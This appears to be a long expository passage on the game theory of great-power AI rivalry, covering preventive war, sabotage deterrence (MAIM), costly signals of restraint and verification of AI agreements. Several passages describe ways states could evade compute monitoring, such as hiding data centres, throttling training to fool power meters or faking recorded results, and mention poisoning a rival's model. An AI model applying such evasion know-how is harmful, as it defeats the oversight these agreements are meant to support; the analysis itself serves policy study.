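In the cases so far, war or racing has come from uncertainty. Fearon showed in 1995 that two states can also fight when each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. This can happen because of a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to be moderate later.

Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 a year. War would permanently destroy 20% of them, and the winner would take the rest. Each state has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.4 a year to each, and both would prefer an equal division. But one state's chance of winning is about to rise to 80%. War will then be worth 0.64 a year to it, so it will accept no less, and the other state can keep at most 0.36. The declining state can expect 0.4 a year if it attacks now. The rising state could offer it everything this year, but if the declining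 state is patient, one good year does not make up for all the poorer ones that follow.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. If *d* now stands for the fraction that war destroys and Δ for the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, a sufficiently patient declining state attacks if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

With 20% destruction, the shift has to be more than 25 percentage points. Here it is 30.

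Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once it is weaker, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. Reassurance about the rival's present motives therefore does not help, because the rival's opportunities will change even if its motives do not. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, both states would prefer a guarantee of restraint to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

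A rising state may therefore gain by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of "compensation" between great powers. In the example, limiting the shift to 20 points would make peace the better choice for the declining state. A country about to pull ahead in AI could do something similar by capping its computing power or sharing its models, if its rival could verify that it had done so.

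Under Powell's condition, the case for a preventive attack depends partly on how much it would destroy. If a war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to justify it, which is a strong argument against preventive war between nuclear powers. An operation that destroyed only 2% would be worthwhile to prevent a shift in power of just over 2 percentage points. But the formula assumes that an attack settles the dispute for good, and an AI rival can replace a destroyed data centre.

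The other feature is how quickly power shifts. States sometimes bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as territory or, today, advanced chips. Fearon found that a state can keep making small concessions without war as long as each one shifts the balance only slightly. Powell showed that a sudden shift can lead to war, though the shift has to be large when war is destructive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to superintelligence and describes the commitment problem as a major source of the risk of pre-emptive war. That conclusion is much stronger if AI capabilities advance suddenly rather than gradually.

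First-strike advantages create the same problem. In the example above, if attacking first raised either side's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, no division of the benefits would keep both sides from attacking. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way. He finds that even in July 1914 they did not believe an attack would come no matter what the diplomats agreed. He expects first-strike advantages mostly to make other disputes harder to settle.

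### From racing to sabotage

If open war is too destructive, a state that fears being overtaken will look for a milder option, and it can start with espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, and military cyber units little excuse to prepare attacks on them, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. The means of sabotage may therefore already be in place when a crisis comes.

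*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the steps that could follow. A state might begin with cyberattacks or by "poisoning" a rival's model (corrupting it so that it works badly). In more extreme cases it might destroy data centres or the supply chain for AI chips. At each step, the target can slow down. It can instead hide its work, guard it and hurry to finish before the next attack, but hurrying confirms the attacker's fears.

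In Root's analysis, mutual sabotage is the equilibrium until cumulative dangers make cooperation possible. Between these two results, Root adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might enable, and each addition makes competition worse.

The finding about repetition contrasts with Abraham and colleagues' model, in which the threat of future racing can restrain both countries. Fearon gives a general reason why such threats may fail. He compares two states with large first-strike advantages to two gunslingers, either of whom could shoot the other in the back and leave him unable to retaliate in any later round.

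### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning the threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals disable the project. Since every state expects this, none tries.

Under MAIM, rivals are supposed to act before the project is finished, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can retaliate after any attack, but MAIM does not rely on retaliation.

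*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists two conditions for stability. Each side must be able to see enough of the other's work, and each must be able to sabotage it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies a longer list from general deterrence theory. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing a red line, which its rivals must be able to explain and monitor. The rivals must be able and willing to carry out their threat. The threatened loss must exceed what the other side hopes to gain, and that side must actually be weighing gains and losses.

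#### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks favours drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs develop their successors without human researchers. MIRI objects that this is the last possible moment to react. Developers can also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. MIRI considers the remedy of using threats to obtain inspections circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish what it cannot yet observe.

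AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. If one large project in twenty crossed the line and intelligence reports were right 90% of the time, about two-thirds of alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that by most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat. The comparison is imperfect, because a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of research done by AI would be much harder to see from abroad than the failure of a power grid.

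#### Whether delay is enough

Sabotage may only slow a project down. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. It expects AI hardware to be a harder target because it is spread over many sites and operators. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

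Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are much more exposed. Data centres are large, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that MAIM only has to hold back dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable.

This defends MAIM as a way of buying time, but deterring a state takes more than delaying it. A state that values superintelligence at 100 and expects to spend 10 on it will go ahead unless sabotage cuts its chance of success below 10%. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from researchers at RAND, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would have lost to sabotage, so it might as well try. They answer that threats can still push a determined state towards less dangerous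 methods and make it spend money on protection. If so, threats would make the race slower and more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

A threat to do more than disable the project would deter better but be harder to believe. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the target can threaten the saboteur in turn. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to some cyberattacks. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case they would not strike.

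#### Protected or exposed

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for a moment of danger that neither could recognise. He argues that nuclear peace came from both sides knowing that a first strike would fail, whereas MAIM requires first strikes to work.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, and that rivals would consider sabotage even if no one had written a doctrine about it. They are right about the motive, but they also recommend that states avoid shielding their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Leaving projects less protected could make sabotage more tempting.

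Mazarr instead recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller also see resilience as a source of stability. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a state reveals hostile intentions when it hardens its project against attack while rejecting negotiation.

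Powell's condition helps explain the disagreement. If a protected project could suddenly give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals would have strong reason to attack before the protection was finished. If progress is gradual and uneven, protection removes the chance of an easy strike without threatening anyone's survival. Mazarr expects gradual progress but acknowledges that leaders who believed otherwise might act as MAIM predicts. MIRI would avoid the problem by drawing the red line much earlier, at chip manufacture or the concentration of computing power. An earlier line would be easier to monitor, but states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI for longer.

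### Binding oneself first

An actor can sometimes gain by removing its own freedom to back down. In the version of chicken introduced earlier, each side gets 3 if both show restraint and −1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If one side visibly binds itself to race, the other does best to give way, since 0 is better than −1, and the first side gets 4.

Its rival can reason the same way, so both may hurry to bind themselves before they know what the other has done. This is the "commitment races" argument. Suppose that when both hurry, both bind themselves with probability *k*, and otherwise each has an equal chance of being first. Hurrying is then worth 2 − 3*k* on average, while waiting is worth 0 against a rival that hurries, so hurrying is better if *k* is below two thirds. Hurrying is also better against a rival that waits, because it yields 4 rather than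 3. Two rational actors could therefore both accept a 60% chance of the worst outcome, for an average payoff of 0.2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had waited.

Under this argument, actors have a perverse reason to avoid information. An actor that learns its rival is already committed has to give way, so it can be better off committing before it finds out. The argument does not apply to every rivalry. In a trust game, an actor does best by committing to restraint.

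MAIM could produce such a race. One country might commit to sabotaging any attempt to build superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney describe an opposite policy for the United States, which they call risky. The United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage while hardening and hiding its projects. Either commitment might succeed alone, but if both governments made theirs irrevocable, they would be committed to a war that neither wanted.

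A conditional commitment is safer. If each side commits to race only if the other does, both can keep the payoff of 3 from mutual restraint. But each must be able to see what the other is doing, and a conditional commitment won't deter a rival that has already committed unconditionally to racing.

### Allies, suppliers and firms

A third state makes fear spread faster because it is one more possible enemy. In the example with costs from 0 to 1.2, arming stopped at 25%. With three states, the share that arms rises to 68%, assuming that a state gains 0.1 only if it alone arms and loses 0.9 if it is unarmed while either of the others arms.

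Allies can also press each other to be tougher. Baliga and Sjöström cite Thucydides' account of how Corinth reproached Sparta for waiting while Athens grew stronger. According to Fearon, the German chancellor feared in 1914 that France and Britain would support Russia simply to avoid alienating it. Leaders may also worry that if they give way in one dispute, other states will expect them to give way again. Fearon mentions this concern for reputation as one explanation of the American wars in Korea and Vietnam.

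Countries outside the race for superintelligence have their own reasons to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders' projects or stealing their models. Such a state has less to lose from a general halt than one with its own project. They also expect a recursion to alarm the leader's allies, who would share the consequences if the leader lost control.

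Suppliers become involved because they are useful to one side. A factory that makes advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan, strengthens the countries it sells to, which makes it a target for sabotage or a blockade by others. Export controls also force it to choose between customers. MIRI's earlier red line would still leave suppliers in the conflict, because it would be drawn at chip factories.

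Private firms own most of the data centres that a saboteur would attack. A company that began by competing for customers may therefore need its government to protect it, and the government will want something in return. Companies also influence governments. MIRI suggests that governments may let companies keep working towards superintelligence because they fear that any intervention would spoil their chance of winning, in which case the firms set the pace of the rivalry between states.

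### Why a hostile posture is hard to reverse

Rivalry creates groups that benefit from it. Baliga and Sjöström count prestige and the support of an important constituency among the private benefits of arming, which reduce its net cost to a leader. In their model, if costs range from 0 to 1.2 and domestic support for an arms programme cuts every government's cost by a quarter, so that the range becomes 0 to 0.9, the share of governments that arm rises from 25% to 100%.

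Powell adds that factions within a country may have their own commitment problem. They cannot bind themselves to a division of the benefits of a later peace, which can lead to a war the country would have avoided if it had acted as one. A ministry or company that had grown during an AI race might accept a truce in exchange for other work, but the next government could cancel the arrangement, so opposing the truce is safer.

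Leaders also commit themselves by making threats in public. Voters may punish a leader who doesn't follow through, and Fearon lists such domestic costs among the ways to make a warning credible. The leader still faces those costs when he or she wants to compromise. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to portray any American deal made under threat of Chinese sabotage as weakness and surrender to blackmail, even if the deal is in the country's interest. They note that fear of war could instead lead the United States to accept a settlement it should have refused.

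## Signals that could show restraint

A rival cannot tell from a promise of restraint alone whether a government intends to hold back, because a government that intends to race while its rival holds back will make the same promise. Baliga and Sjöström found that such talk can still prevent some arms races.

A costly signal is an act that shows an actor's aims because an actor with other aims would find the sacrifice too great. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* gives the example of sanctions, which cause economic losses that a government would not accept if it cared little about the dispute.

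### What a signal has to cost

A signal can separate restrained actors from hostile ones only if a restrained actor loses less by sending it than it gains from its rival's trust, and a hostile actor would lose more than it would gain from that trust.

A restrained government in the trust game gets a payoff of 3 if its rival trusts it, because both then hold back, and 1 if both race. It will therefore give up as much as 2 to be trusted. A hostile government races either way. If it gets 2.5 from racing alone and 1 if both race, it will give up at most 1.5 to be trusted. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by 1.75 separates the two, because only the restrained government gains by sending it.

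If racing alone is worth 4, as in the original prisoner's dilemma, the hostile government will accept a loss of up to 3 to send the signal, more than the restrained one will. A signal then can't separate them if both lose the same amount by sending it. The hostile government would have to lose more, for instance 3.5 instead of 1. In Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Signalling* (2005), signalling costs must likewise differ between types. Giving up computing power might have this effect, since a government that does not mean to race has less use for it.

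A signal can change a rival's decision even if some hostile governments copy it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a government is restrained, and will hold back only if that chance is above 50%. If all restrained governments send the signal and half the hostile ones copy it, seeing the signal raises the rival's estimate to 57%, which is enough for it to hold back.

### Four kinds of costly signal

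Scholars of international relations have mostly applied this idea to threats. In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a threat believable: tying hands and sinking costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more by asking when the sender bears a loss and whether the size of that loss depends on its later actions. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's CSET, applied all four to AI. The table combines some of its examples with others.

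| Kind | When the sender pays | Example for a state | Example for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge or a vote in an international body | A promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| **Sunk costs** | Now, whatever it does later | Building large facilities to test AI | Paying for its own test facilities |
| **Instalment costs** | Later, whatever it does | Keeping continuous accounts of how data centres use their chips | Losing revenue by holding back a finished model |
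| **Reducible costs** | Now, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Leaving chips abroad as a deposit | Investing in models whose workings people can inspect |

Anthropic, for example, held back its Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product. Many acts combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost.

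Quek tested the four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Average rating | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
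| **Sunk costs** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Instalment costs** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible costs** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when the sender could recover the cost. For the other kinds of signal, a low-cost threat was no more believable than a free one, perhaps because the low cost suggested that the sender was unwilling to pay more. The free signals differed only in their wording, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The participants were judging threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently.

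Earlier experiments by Quek, in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found that senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but that receivers did not give way as the senders expected. A government may likewise overestimate how much its sacrifices reassure a rival.

### When a show of resolve looks like aggression

A state can also use costly signals to show that it will fight if challenged. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and that report was among the last that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received before he proposed a settlement. Quek classes both steps as reducible costs, because they would have offset some of their expense by reducing American losses if war had come.

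These signals were believable because they made war less damaging for the sender, which is also why they could frighten a rival that feared an attack. Carl Spaatz, the US Air Force chief of staff, thought Soviet shelter-building could be one of the best indicators of Soviet intentions. A government that protects its data centres to show that sabotage would fail can alarm its rival in the same way.

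In Fearon's analysis, tying hands also creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does, because it makes retreat expensive.

Even a signal of restraint can cause alarm. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret weapons designed with AI, rivals might infer that such weapons were close. *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges this risk but considers such an announcement weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near.

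### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, examines whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if a lead in AI gave it the power to do so. Patell and Guest call such a threat "trampling". The reassurance is meant to remove a motive for preventive attack.

In the model, the leading state sends a signal and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and can trample the rival. Suppose war would lower each side's payoff by 10, and trampling would raise a hostile leader's payoff by 50 but add nothing to a restrained leader's.

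Sunk and instalment costs cannot distinguish a restrained leader from a hostile one. A restrained leader will give up at most 10, the amount it saves by avoiding war. A hostile leader will give up as much as 60, because it also keeps its chance to gain 50 later. Any signal demanding enough to deter the hostile leader therefore also deters the restrained one.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because the leader bears the loss only if it tramples its rival. A penalty of 30 still leaves a hostile leader with a gain of 20, but 50 or more removes the incentive. Both kinds of leader will accept such a penalty to avoid war, so the rival learns nothing about the leader's aims. But the rival no longer needs to know them, because even a hostile leader would do better to keep its word.

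Patell and Guest identify two problems that a decisive advantage would make worse:

- The power-shift problem is that future gains may dwarf any cost a government can impose on itself today. If trampling were worth 500 instead of 50, the penalty would have to be ten times as large. A sum that looks enormous now might also be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.
- The type-shift problem is that aims and leaders change. If trampling would cost the rival 100 and war would cost it 10, the rival will hold off only if it sees at most a 10% chance that a restrained leader will turn hostile. If it values its survival at 1,000, the limit is 1%.

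The US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 and removed the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). This reversal concerned access to software, so it is only weak evidence about decisions on war, but a rival would have to predict American conduct across several elections.

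### Removing the option

A state could avoid both problems by making itself unable to exploit its lead. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The state could build AI systems that cannot do certain things, such as design decisive weapons, or systems that can do them but refuse even when their operators ask.

Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse that reliably. The rival would also have to confirm that the known systems had these limits and that no secret system lacked them. Harmless-looking research could still produce a technology useful for attack, and a ban broad enough to prevent this might rule out much valuable science.

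A limited system might also help to build an unlimited successor. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system would help to build its successor only if the successor had the same limits. But developers rely on being able to correct an AI system's goals, and this rule would deliberately take away some of that ability. If someone had chosen mistaken or malicious principles, the rule could make them permanent.

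### What a government could do now

Most of the measures in *Demonstrating Restraint* fall short of a guarantee. They differ in how much new technology they need:

| Measure | Technology | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Diplomacy and appointing officials with a record of restraint** | None needed | Later leaders can reverse it |
| **More control by Congress over first strikes** | None needed | Short or covert attacks may escape it |
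| **Respect for sovereignty in model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave** | Exists for a signal, but not for a guarantee | Developers can rewrite them and users can get round them |
| **Chips that block dangerous capabilities** | May take several years to develop | General research ability may be enough to invent weapons |
| **Escrow, a deposit that the state loses if it attacks** | Remote use of chips held abroad is already possible | The deposit may be too small |
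| **Active shields, weapons that work only in defence** | Does not yet exist in a reliable form | Either side may deceive the sensors |
| **Automatic degradation, which disables key assets after a first strike** | Does not yet exist in a reliable form | A false alarm could disarm an innocent state |

Patell and Guest accept that no near-term measure would be enough alone, and recommend combining several. Combining them helps if different people would have to agree before the government could break its promise, but much less if one president could replace the officials, order new model specifications and bypass Congress.

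Congress could be the strongest near-term check, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill required the president to consult Congress before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-run first strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours. For covert action, existing law lets the president inform only eight congressional leaders in some cases and delay notice in others.

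In the escrow proposal, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The chips could stay there indefinitely, so nobody would have to decide when to return the deposit. But the deposit would have to be worth at least as much as the gain from attacking, a difficulty Tan's liability scheme also faces. A hostile United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the holder and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest think the country is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

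Active shields would have to recognise an attack correctly even though both sides would have reasons to fool them. A simpler system, such as a US missile that disables itself inside a rival's borders, would only have to detect its own location. The rival would still have to check that the United States had no large stock of ordinary missiles.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

A rival may doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample others. *Demonstrating Restraint* finds that a rival with such doubts needs much less reassurance.

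With the earlier costs of 10 for war and 100 for being trampled, a rival that is certain of an American advantage will attack unless it puts the chance of American hostility at 10% or less. If it instead sees a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible and a 50% chance that the United States will obtain it if so, the combined chance is 15%. The rival will then hold off if it puts the chance of hostility at about 67% or less, so even weak signals of restraint could be enough to prevent an attack. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs the promise of restraint to last only that long.

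The same calculation suggests that reassuring rivals will become harder if AI progress convinces them that a decisive advantage is coming. At a combined chance of 60%, the limit on hostility falls to 17%. American officials and companies that advertise a coming decisive advantage therefore weaken any promise not to use it.

### Exploitation and broken promises

Hendrycks and Khoja hold that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks that states might build trust deliberately. They answer the objection that reassurance is an undue concession by arguing that the United States would be protecting itself from war. They note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win. They also concede that a state that can bind itself may face pressure to make less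 reasonable promises.

A state is more exposed to exploitation when it slows its development than when it promises not to misuse a lead, because slowing down lets a rival catch up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, nevertheless recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". The United States would then seek a joint slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. The option to resume limits the loss, provided that the United States recognises China's determination in time. The length of a pause is a poor measure of its effect. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced in November 2026, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

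Promises also need someone to punish those who break them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest also cite a survey experiment by Takei, which found, by contrast, that the prospect of such punishment can make assurances credible. Even so, the risk to reputation would restrain a hostile leader only if it outweighed the value of world dominance.

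Developers' promises have a similar weakness. From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, though it could relax this commitment if competitors did not take equivalent precautions. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, arguing that a company that slowed down alone would let less responsible developers take the lead. In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) also reported that it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. This weakens a pledge because outsiders cannot tell when the company has broken it.

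In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasoning but report that some people lost trust in its commitments. They believe an actual pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the risks seriously. The new policy instead commits Anthropic to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Competitors cannot easily exploit that promise, but it has no effect until one of them adopts such safeguards.

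## Verification of agreements, and bargains that do without it

A government that can check what its rival is doing has less need to know the rival's intentions. If verification works well enough, even a hostile state will comply with an agreement, because cheating would leave it worse off on average.

### When cheating stops paying

Whether a secret violation is worth attempting depends on four quantities:

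- *q* is the probability that the other side discovers it in time to respond.
- *G* is what the cheater gains, compared with compliance, if the other side does not.
- *P* is the penalty if it does, such as the loss from a renewed race.
- *H* is the value of the head start that the cheater builds up during the detection lag and keeps afterwards.

On average, cheating yields (1 − *q*)*G* + *q*(*H* − *P*). As long as the penalty exceeds the head start, this is negative if

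*q* > *G* / (*G* + *P* − *H*).

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which two countries pause frontier AI development. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks the pause and the other never responds, and 1 if both race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. In Gan's model, a cheater loses its whole head start if its rival responds in time, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The table shows how the required chance would rise if the cheater kept some of its head start.

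| Value of the head start kept | Detection must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 1.5 | Even certain detection is not enough |

A long detection lag increases the head start and lowers *q*, because a discovery that comes too late doesn't count. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, so the leader has 12 months to notice the violation. Monitoring that takes 31 months on average to expose a violation has a 32% chance of exposing it within those 12 months.

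This tests only whether a state would be deterred from cheating. A state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The required chance of detection is also low because the prize is modest. If a successful breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, as it might be to a state that expected a decisive strategic advantage, the chance of detection would have to be above 83%.

The penalty deters only if the other side would impose it. In the example it would, because resuming the race is worth 1 to that side, while staying paused as the rival cheats is worth only 0.6. Gan also considers a much more dangerous scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather stay paused than resume the race in response to a violation, so at first no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes believable after about six months, once safety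 research has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe.

Agreements also get harder to verify as they age. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. In the example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and each country will pay for it only up to what it gains from the agreement. The countries reach that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and a verified commitment to equal safety research extends it to 25.5. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

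The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and they assume that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would pass the leader, but after restarting, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. Growing computing power shortens the catch-up time, so an agreement that also froze the supply of chips would avoid the problem.

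### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assess how well verification methods would work against a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. The table gives their estimates of how long each method would take to develop, along with later findings.

| Method | What it can reveal | What evades it | Readiness |
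|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | Who owns each chip and where it is | Chips sold before tracking began, and smuggling | Under a year |
| **Remote location checks** | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says | Extracting the secret key that identifies the chip | 2 to 4 years |
| **Satellite images and power records** | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites | Available now |
| **On-site counts and cameras** | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Undeclared sites | Under a year for counts, under two for watching every entrance |
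| **Re-running recorded work** | Whether chips did what their owner declared | Code that fakes the result, and undeclared chips | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| **Limits on connections** | Whether chips could join a large training run | Training methods that exchange less data | Possible with small changes to existing equipment |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Almost any violation | Small, loyal teams | Available now |

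#### Tracking chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

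Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would remain unaccounted for.

#### Finding hidden data centres

Satellite images reveal large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below that.

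Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre's steady load distinguishes it from most commercial buildings, which use less power at night, but not from cryptocurrency mines or paper mills.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the practical limit at about 10,000 chips, or between 10,000 and 100,000 if the owner is hiding the site. The first figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

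This limit matters more if an agreement bans smaller training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass the lowest threshold in about three days and the highest in about eight years. Satellites could therefore help to enforce the highest threshold but not the lowest.

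#### Checking what known chips are doing

A data-centre operator could keep a record of every job its chips run. Inspectors would then rerun a sample of these jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. The records also show how much computing time is unaccounted for and could be used for a violation. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, records that account for 95% of the time leave enough to run 5,000 chips continuously. The main drawback is that inspectors' equipment needs access to the code, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

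Inspectors could limit the connections between chips without access to code. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions in text requires little outside communication. Inspectors could therefore confine chips to groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and slow links to everything else. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon. But it could also block permitted work with images and video.

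Power meters alone are easier to evade. An operator could run a training job 20% slower to make its power use look like ordinary service, and a state would readily accept that slowdown.

Commercial cloud providers could check their customers as banks do. But as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, this leaves out organisations that run their own chips and so have no provider to report on them.

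#### Asking the people involved

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can expose hidden sites as well as misuse of known ones. They work better when more people know about the violation. If each of 200 participants had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 participants, the chance falls to 18%. A government would also make reports less likely by choosing people it trusted and threatening to punish anyone who talked.

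*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation in time, together they would have a 66% chance. The combined chance is lower if one trick, such as using an undeclared site, defeats several methods.

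The technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could probably get around them until researchers made substantial progress, and a year later Koopmanschap and Barten still described important details as unfinished. Diplomacy has not reached the stage of inspections either. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

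### Four hard cases

Researchers keep finding better algorithms, which train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year. In a little over three years, 10,000 chips would be enough, and satellites might no longer find the site. The agreement would then have to lower its threshold, which would bring many more data centres under inspection. Tracking individual chips is less affected because it doesn't depend on the size of the building, but it cannot locate chips that disappeared before tracking began.

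A state could distribute a training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips, which is one reason they would rather track chips than search for buildings. Connection limits would help at known sites.

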